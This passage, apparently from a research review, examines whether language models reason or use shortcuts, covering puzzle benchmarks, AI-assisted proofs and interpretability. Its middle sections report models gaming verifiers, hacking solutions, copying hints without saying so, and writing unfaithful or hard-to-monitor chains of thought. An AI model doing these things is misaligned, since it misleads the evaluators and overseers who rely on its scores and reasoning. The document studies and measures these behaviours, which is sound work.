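Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the Apple team's river-crossing puzzles have no solution, was correct. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible. They later restricted their analysis to five pairs or fewer. They pointed out that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Accumulated slips are unlikely to explain this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the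 Tower of Hanoi.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. A boat for two can carry at most three pairs across. Gemini did well on these short puzzles, so the Apple team's result on them did not hold for every reasoning model of the time. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

Solving the 100-pair problem takes 197 crossings but almost no planning, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over, without any actor leaving their own agent. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. A test that only makes problems longer can therefore leave out those that are hard because they require search.

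### Problems newer than the training data

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that didn't exist when its training ended. In 2024 the company Scale AI used this to check scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. It commissioned GSM1k, a set of over a thousand new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K. The strongest models of the time did nearly as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K.

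Competitions provide new problems every year. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American high school math competition, than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. They suggest that the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data. This is plausible, but each year has only 30 problems. If a model had a 60% chance of solving each problem, its scores in two years would typically differ by about 10 percentage points by chance. One year's exam can also be easier for people than another's but harder for models.

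Testing a model on competition problems as soon as they appear reduces the risk of leakage. In July 2025, a month after the Apple paper came out, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers keep the problems secret until the exam. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts that success with the collapse on simple puzzles.

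Testing a model on a new problem rules out recall of that problem, but not recall of a similar one. Competition setters often reuse ideas, so a model may have trained on an older problem that is worded differently but has the same solution. Shortcuts can also work on new problems. The first-name rule for height puzzles would work on a puzzle written tomorrow, as long as the premises ran from the tallest person down. A tester who wants to rule out such shortcuts has to change the structure of the problems as well as use new ones.

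The protection is also temporary. Once people discuss a problem online, the next model may train on it. Developers may continue training a model after its stated cut-off date, and a model with access to the web can look up the answer. A dated test therefore needs a record of when the problems became public, when the model's training ended and what the model could look up during the test.

### What the Jacobian counterexample rules out

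In 2026 AI helped settle several famous unsolved problems. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn each point into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends any two sufficiently close points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map also sends distant points to different places, so that another polynomial map can undo it.

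In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule. The output for a point (x, y, z) has three coordinates:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with a short calculation. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. They report that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

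The model couldn't have recalled the counterexample, because nobody had found one before. If anything, its training data would have led it away from one. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that, a couple of days after the announcement, Claude insisted that the conjecture was still open.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao argues that the model is unlikely to have found the map by trying a huge number of possibilities, because such a map is "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". He points out that the map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant (Tao's post gives 1,299, a slip in the arithmetic), and all of them have to be zero. The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven,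 each with 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 to adjust.

A rough count supports him. The coefficients in Alpöge's map are whole numbers between −12 and 12. Even if we knew this in advance, there would be 25³⁶⁰, or about 10⁵⁰³, maps to try.

This rules out blind search, but not a search that uses ideas to narrow the possibilities. Tao describes one such idea, which other mathematicians found after the announcement. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, so multiplying the parts back together sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if the linear factor and the quadratic don't share a root, a tiny change to the pair can't make the linear factor switch places with a factor of the quadratic. Nearby pairs therefore give different products, as long as the scale of the factors is fixed. The remaining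 step is to cut this map down to three dimensions in a way that leaves ordinary three-dimensional space.

Someone with this idea would have had far fewer maps to try. But the explanation came after the map, so we can't tell from it whether Fable used the same idea, a different one or many guided guesses. Guided guessing wouldn't rule out reasoning either, because Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a kind of search, and mathematicians also try many examples before they find one that works. Tao's remark distinguishes reasoning only from blind search. We would need the record of the model's attempts to distinguish reasoning from other kinds of guided search.

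### How the other results came about

Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that solved the problem in one shot. If so, this result is the clearest evidence of what a model can do without a mathematician guiding each step.

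Work on the Riemann hypothesis involved more collaboration. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to resolve it, but improved a lower bound on the share of the zeros that satisfy the hypothesis.

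On November 20 Alpöge announced a full proof that he and Claude had found together. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. We can't attribute the whole discovery to the model's reasoning, since choosing a promising direction is a large part of solving a problem that no one else has solved.

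The proof is correct. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof and that two tools confirmed it proves the right statement. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

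These checks rule out a right answer that rests on an invalid argument, a common problem when testers look only at final answers. They don't show how Alpöge and Claude found the argument. Rubinstein also lists published results that the proof uses. Using them doesn't make the proof a shortcut, because mathematicians build on published results too, and someone still had to combine them in a new way.

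The three results show that a model, with or without a human partner, can sometimes produce a valid argument that is not in its training data. But each is a single success on a single problem, so we can't infer that a model reasons systematically or how often it would succeed on similar problems.

### Epoch AI's research tasks

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on more ordinary research. They gave the models tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to staff. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks.

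*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

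The study shows that a model capable of difficult reasoning can still lack the judgement to improve a first attempt. It is not direct evidence of shortcuts, because an unoriginal research plan can be well reasoned. The people who set the standard also did the grading, and there were few tasks, with 11 in the October round according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Brilliant on hard problems, unreliable on easy ones

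A model can genuinely solve famous problems and still fail simple ones, partly because a mathematical discovery needs only one success, while a reliability test counts every failure. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof, and a program can recognise a valid proof. In 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. The same model might get a tenth of simple questions wrong. Repeated attempts don't explain the result from OpenAI's model if it really needed only one, although a company may try a model on many open problems and announce only the ones it solves.

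Being able to check answers may also explain why first attempts were a weakness at Epoch but not in mathematics. A model working in Lean can check whether a proof works and try again if it fails. There is no similar check for a dull research plan, so the model has to detect the fault itself, which is unlikely if it rates its own work above better work. This explanation is a guess, because Hong and colleagues didn't compare the same tasks with and without such a check.

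Familiarity can also make an easy problem harder for a model, as it did with the riddles whose trick had been removed. Unsolved problems have no well-known answer to mislead a model, and those in mathematics are usually stated precisely too.

Part of the contrast may come from comparing older and newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 failed most of the plain riddles, but Fable found the Jacobian counterexample. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives one experienced user's judgement that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in some areas, but no longer because of simple errors. Giving Fable 5.2 the same riddles would show whether the model family that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis still answers plain questions as if they contained a trick.

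## Checking how a correct answer was reached

The tests described so far can miss a shortcut that still works after the problem changes, and a strong model has more ways to reach an answer that the grader will accept. For example, if a question asks which whole number below 200 meets some condition, a model that can't derive the number may still find it by trying every candidate, and its final answer will look the same as a derived one. Some researchers therefore examine how models reached the answers that graders accepted.

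### Renaming the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that list some trains, their cars and the direction each train travels. The model has to state a short rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. Their smallest example has two trains:

- train0 has car0, which is red, and goes east.
- train1 has car1, which is blue, and goes west.

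A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model could also answer "train0 goes east and train1 goes west", which only repeats the directions given in the question. A verifier that checks only whether the answer gives each train the right direction will accept both.

Helff and colleagues recheck the same answer after renaming the objects, a method they call Isomorphic Perturbation Testing ("isomorphic" means having the same structure). The first and second trains become t1 and t2, and their cars become c1 and c2, but the colours and directions don't change. The rule about red cars still identifies t1 as eastbound and excludes t2. The list fails because it doesn't include t1. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails with the new ones.

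This check applies the invariance argument to the model's answer instead of to the model. The model answers only once, so random variation between attempts can't cause a failure. The model also can't misread the renamed version, because a program does the checking.

However, some lists would still pass after the renaming. A model could describe every eastbound train by its cars, as in "a train goes east if it has a short red car and a long green one, or three blue ones". If the description fits no westbound train, it passes whatever names are used, even if it has nothing to do with the real pattern. Testing the rule on additional trains would expose it.

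### Which models gave lists

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models they classed as not trained against verifiers. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

The table shows results for the 250 hardest puzzles, in percent. The last column adds the correct rules and the shortcuts, which gives the score each model would have received without the renaming.

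| Model | Correct rules | Shortcuts | Score without renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3 | 74 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary verifier would have put GPT-5-nano well ahead of GPT-5, although it found almost no rules.

Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra computation to look for shortcuts, but it still mostly helped them solve the puzzles. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5-mini found about 550 correct rules at low effort and 795 at high effort, an increase roughly three times as large as its increase in shortcuts.

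They interpret the lists as a way of gaming the check, not as a failure to understand the task. In one case GPT-5 wrote what looked like a rule but named particular cars, roughly "a train goes east if it has this car, or that car". They see this as a sign of pressure to hide the shortcut, though GPT-5 may just have been following the instruction to write a rule.

GPT-4o failed nearly all the hard puzzles but never gave a list, so inability alone doesn't explain the lists. But 70% of GPT-5-mini's shortcuts at high effort came from the hardest quarter of the puzzles. GPT-5-mini may have interpreted the question correctly, failed to find a rule, and given an answer that would pass. The test can't show whether it could have found the rule with more effort.

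The link to training is also less clear than the contrast between groups suggests. Helff and colleagues only presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo 3 models, whose training is public, were trained against verifiers but produced no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training, produced 13 shortcuts.

### Changing only the verifier

Helff and colleagues tested whether the verifier can cause the behaviour by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the ordinary verifier and the other using the verifier that renames the objects.

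For the first 250 steps with the ordinary verifier, the model's answers scored about the same with and without renaming. After that, the score with the original names kept rising while the score with new names levelled off. By the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale, while in the other run it stayed near zero.

Since nothing else differed, this is good evidence that a flawed verifier can teach a model a shortcut. The evidence comes from a single pair of runs with a fairly small model, and all the puzzles are about trains. Helff and colleagues leave open whether this also happens in other kinds of reasoning, such as mathematics.

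A flawed verifier doesn't always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained three small models with the original tests, about three per task, and again with about 105 tests per task. For the main model, roughly half of the undeserved rewards went to programs with real bugs. Yet wrong programs did not become more common over 400 training steps, and the two versions of the model scored within about 0.2 percentage points of each other on new tasks. The models had already produced the same kinds of wrong output before training.

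One possible reason for the difference is that listing the trains works on every puzzle, so training keeps rewarding the same habit, whereas a wrong program that happens to pass three tests helps with only one task. Zhang's models were also much smaller, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

### Solution hacking

Renaming works when the answer is a rule that a program can apply. Most benchmark answers are numbers, formulas or names, so a tester has to read the solution to find out how the model reached the answer.

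Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, audited solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They define solution hacking as reaching the correct answer while replacing an essential step with a shortcut. Such a solution bypasses the reasoning the problem was meant to test and doesn't independently establish the answer. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the percentage matched, but it never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out.

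The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The last two figures combine eleven models, some fairly old. They fall to 16.1% and 26.3% when only the strongest current version from each model family is included.

These rates include solutions with wrong final answers, even though the definition requires a correct one. For judging a benchmark score, the share of hacked answers among those marked correct is more useful. It ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, and was 21.0% for GPT-5.5.

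Ren and colleagues suspect that training on final answers alone encourages hacking, but they didn't test this. If they are right, other changes in training have partly offset this effect. The hacking rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. It then rose to 35.2% in Claude Opus 4.8.

### How reliable the audit is

The detector is a vote among three language models, none of which judges its own solutions. To calibrate it, specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, with only one specialist labelling each. We therefore don't know how often two specialists would agree, which matters because some cases were borderline.

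On those solutions, the detector caught 61% of the hacks that the specialists had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but that is safe only if hacks are common everywhere. If only a tenth of a model's solutions were hacks, a detector with these error rates would flag 0.1 × 61% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 21%, of the solutions, which is more than double the true rate.

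The error rates evidently vary, since the detector flagged hardly any easy solutions. When Ren and colleagues applied a separate correction to an earlier version of the detector, the estimates rose in all three subjects. The overall rates for hard problems are therefore probably too low, but a low rate for a single model could be mostly false alarms.

The detector's misses also show how convincing an invalid solution can look. One model wrote that it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime. The detector accepted this statement, but the specialist did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

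### Is guessing and checking a shortcut?

Ren and colleagues accept guessing and checking if testing candidates is a recognised method for the problem and the check is conclusive. Someone solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 could try whole numbers and find that 2 and 3 work. If they also point out that a quadratic equation has at most two solutions, their method is as conclusive as using the standard formula.

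One of Ren and colleagues' examples of hacking seems to meet this standard. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby and multiplied sets of six until the product matched. Ren and colleagues object that the model replaced the intended derivation with a numerical search and checked only that its candidate primes multiplied to the given number. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so once the product matches, no other answer is possible. The method would also work on any other problem of this form, so it is a systematic procedure.

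The thallium answer was unsupported, which is a fault in the reasoning. The prime factors were fully supported, so any fault is in the question, which can't test number theory if a search can solve it. Similarly, the Jacobian counterexample is valid even if the model found it by guessing.

Counting both kinds of case as hacking makes the rates hard to interpret, but cases like the prime factors are probably a minority. Numerical search and enumeration account for 16% of the hacks in mathematics and at most 6% in physics and chemistry. In physics, 66% of the hacks relied on a guessed or remembered formula, and in chemistry 60% relied on a guessed answer. These solutions are poor evidence that a model can derive the result, though a working scientist may write the same thing, since scientists look things up.

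### Telling models not to guess

If models that hack answers could also solve the problems properly, they should produce more valid solutions when told not to guess. Ren and colleagues tested four instructions. The strictest required the model to name its method first, label each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess. The table shows its effect on a set of hard mathematics problems, in percent. The third row is the difference between the first two.

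| | Standard prompt | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.6 | 37.3 |
| Correct and not hacked | 41.2 | 35.2 |
| Correct but hacked | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| Declined to answer | 0 | 27.3 |

Most of the hacked answers disappeared, and the model often declined to answer instead. Ren and colleagues infer that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts. The figures only narrowly support this, since 7.3 of the 13.3 points lost were hacked answers and the other 6.0 were answers that the detector classified as sound. The instruction also made models decline to answer problems they could solve.

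A milder instruction allowed exhaustive searches when they were the intended method. Across all three subjects, it cut the share of hacked solutions from 22.3% to 12.6%, while the share of correct answers reached without hacking barely changed (34.7% before and 35.1% after). It is therefore the better choice for measuring ability.

Instructing models to prove that their answer was the only possible one raised the share of correct, unhacked solutions on competition mathematics from 51.9% to 56.2%. Models may therefore sometimes guess on problems they could have solved properly. The instruction produced no such gain on the hardest problems. A model could also respond to these instructions by making its guesses look more like derivations, and the detector would miss some of these guesses.

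### Removing a hint

An auditor has to judge whether a solution depended on a shortcut. A tester who planted the shortcut can remove it and check whether the model still reaches the same answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* defines shortcut reasoning by this test.

The researchers planted shortcuts in mathematics and programming questions for models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Some prompts gave the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. Other mathematics questions had the correct answer as their index number, and the model had trained on many questions with this pattern. They also trained models with a faulty verifier that accepted any number divisible by 5.

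One of these last models had to find the constant term in (1 + x²)(1 − 1/x)⁶. It correctly found the two contributions, 1 and 15, but gave their sum as 15, which the faulty verifier accepts, instead of 16. The reasoning was correct until this last step, so a reader who skimmed it would probably have approved it.

Comparing one attempt with the hint to one without it can mislead. Suppose a model ignores the hint and has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Of the problems it solves with the hint present, it will fail about half without it, and the test will wrongly label those answers as shortcuts. The test can also make the opposite mistake, because a model may copy the hint on a problem it could have solved, and its answer will be labeled genuine. Repeating each version several times reduces the first kind of error but not the second.

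A wrong hint deals with the second kind. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct hint with an incorrect one, which they describe as stricter than removing it. A model that works the problem out should still get it right, but a model that copies the hint will fail. *CRoS* (2026) uses wrong hints only on open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. If the model then gives the same wrong answer as the hint, an ordinary mistake or a lucky guess is an unlikely explanation.

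### Settling on an answer early

Wang and colleagues also looked for a way to detect shortcuts without knowing what the hint is. They reasoned that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that exploits one should reach its answer early, however much it writes afterwards.

In one experiment, researchers cut off the chain of thought at various points and made the model answer immediately. A model that had learned to copy a hint could often give the rewarded answer after a small part of its chain of thought, while a model trained without hints needed most of it.

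*When Confidence Rises Too Early* uses a similar method but doesn't need to know which answer earns the reward. At each cut, it measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are for the first token of the answer:

C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. C is 0 if the model is certain and becomes more negative as the probabilities spread out. With four equally likely tokens, C is −1.39. If one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, C is −0.17.

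For one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, the shortcut solution in mathematics showed more early confidence than the genuine one in 78% of pairs with the professor's hint and 87% with the index number. In programming, the figures were 64% and 77%. Chance would give 50% in each case. The researchers also had GPT-4o read the written reasoning and look for shortcuts, but it did worse than the early-confidence measure in every setting.

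But a model can also be confident early because the question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the far larger models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, where many questions require only recall, the models could usually give their final answer near the start but kept writing as if still undecided. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, they settled on an answer more gradually. Stopping the models once they were confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with about the same accuracy.

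*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in one step, well before they stop writing. Early commitment is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut by itself. A tester should compare it with how early the model commits on the same problem without a hint. Wang and colleagues used the model before it was trained on hints as their baseline.

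The measure is most informative for problems that no model could solve immediately. In a height puzzle with three people, both the first-name rule and a valid comparison could produce an answer right away. But if the puzzle has a chain of thirty people in shuffled order, a model that has high confidence in its answer before writing down any links is probably not following the chain.

### The chain of thought as a record

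Audits rely on the model's written reasoning, so they are only as reliable as that reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions for a chain of thought to reflect how a model reached its answer. The text must determine the answer, contain everything in the question that affected the answer, and influence the answer, so that changing the text can change the answer.

According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models used a hint in the prompt, they typically mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 20% of the time. A solution can therefore read like an independent derivation when the answer came from the prompt.

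The same thing happens without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and also when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. Its reasoning for the first answer compared hemispheres, while its reasoning for the second was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

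Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. A different wording can make a model recall different facts, which may explain some of these cases but not all of them, because in some pairs the model used the same facts and changed its argument.

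The researchers also found invalid steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. It then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work, and wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for n ≥ 2. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the model had not proved it. When they gave Claude the same step in a separate conversation, it identified the step as invalid.

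Whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer is a separate question. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open models partway through problems they had solved. The models usually recovered, even from false statements or passages of random characters. They often wrote much more afterwards, in some cases adding more than twice the original length, which suggests that they were repairing the damaged text rather than ignoring it.

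Paraphrasing the models' reasoning did more lasting damage. The paraphrases kept the content but removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", and accuracy fell. So the text influences the answer, but partly through wording that prompts the model to look for mistakes, which a list of the logical steps would leave out.

The written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that reached this conclusion. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported in December 2025 that the chains of thought of most leading reasoning models were fairly informative about the models' behaviour, and that longer ones were more informative. Chains of thought may not stay this informative. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report that the chain of thought of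 its later model Astra reveals less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting an answer than for certifying one. If an essential step is invalid, as in the Putnam solution, the text doesn't support the answer, however the model found it. A text with only valid steps is a sound argument, which may be all that a reader of a proof needs, but it doesn't show that the model will use the same method on the next problem.

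A tester can check whether the model relies on a written step by editing that step. In a height puzzle with thirty people, she could replace a name halfway through the model's written reasoning and let it continue. If the model changes its answer or goes back and corrects the name, it is using the text. If it continues from the wrong name and still gives the original answer, that answer probably did not come from the written reasoning.

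## Looking inside the model for the method it used

Several methods could usually have produced a model's answers, and its written reasoning may describe one it didn't use. Researchers can get more direct evidence by recording activity inside the network, altering part of it and checking whether the answer changes. They call this mechanistic interpretability.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Parts called attention heads copy information from one token to another, while neurons respond to patterns at a single token. The activations at the last token determine what the model writes next.

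### Copying activity from one run into another

The main technique is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used it to find the parts of Llama3-8B that do arithmetic. The researchers gave the model "21 + 17 =" and stored its activations. Then they gave it "226 − 68 =" but replaced the activations of one part of the network with the stored ones. If the model became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the answer depended on that part.

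They measured the effect with

E = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38))/P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158))/P*(158)],

where P is the probability of an answer before the replacement and P* the probability after it. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.05, E is (4 + 1)/2, or 2.5. A part that makes no difference scores 0.

Patching shows more than reading the activations with a probe, because a probe may find the correct answer in a layer even if the network doesn't use it there. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying activations from a successful run into a failed one to see whether the model then answers correctly.

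### Adding on a circle

The clearest example of a general method comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. The numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

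The network had learned to turn addition into rotation:

1. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines the two numbers using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only when c is correct.
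4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

The network would be prone to mistakes if it used only one value of k. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn of 113. Over all five values, weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

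When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the network used the method, because a description that only fit its answers would not predict both results.

The network had trained on only 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but did badly on the rest until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, when its accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The general method had been developing throughout, and accuracy jumped as the memorised answers faded. For a while, the network had a general method that did not show in its test scores, which is the kind of interference Millière and Rathkopf warn about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field,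 describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated this way of tracking a method as it forms.

### Many rough rules

Nikankin and his co-authors found a quite different method in four larger models, including Llama3-8B. These models had learned arithmetic from ordinary text and seemed to combine many narrow rules. One neuron in Llama3-8B responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Other neurons responded to last digits, remainders or the size of one of the numbers.

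Several such rules can together pick out the exact answer, even if each one is rough. Suppose four of them apply to 226 − 68, and each gives one point to every answer that fits it. The rule for answers from 150 to 180 matches the real neuron, and the other three are of kinds the study found.

| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
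| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 152 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only 158 gets all four points. None of the rules has to carry out the whole subtraction, because the last digits, 6 and 8, are enough to show that the result ends in 8, and rough sizes are enough for the ranges. If the rule for 130 to 160 fails, 158 still has the most points, but it ties with 152 and 155 if the rule about the last digit fails.

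To check that the model depended on such rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. That fits a system in which several rules support each answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the later layers to work well.

The classification is looser than the experiments, because a neuron counted as following a rule if at least 60% of the problems that activated it most were ones the rule covered. Because there were hundreds of possible rules, some neurons may match one that isn't their main function. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types in terms that people recognise, so the network may divide the computation differently.

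### Two descriptions of the same activity

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama3.1-8B, and concluded that all three add by a general method similar to the one in the small network. The models represented each number partly by its size and partly by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. When they replaced the activity of important neurons in GPT-J with values calculated from this description, GPT-J kept about 75% of its performance.

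*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into studies that found algorithms and studies that found rules of thumb. But both descriptions can fit the same neuron. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a rule about last digits, and its activity also repeats every ten numbers, like a wave. The disagreement is about whether such neurons belong to one calculation. Isolating the step that turns the circles for a and b into the circles for a + b would show this, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not do so. They say the circular method may be one of several that a model uses.

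Internal evidence can also fit more than one method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that rules of thumb described its models' behaviour better than the alternatives it tried, but it doesn't rule out exact computation and notes that a model may use both.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced similar processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they approximated the network with 30 million "features", parts that often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They used the features to form hypotheses, then tested them by altering the activity of the real model.

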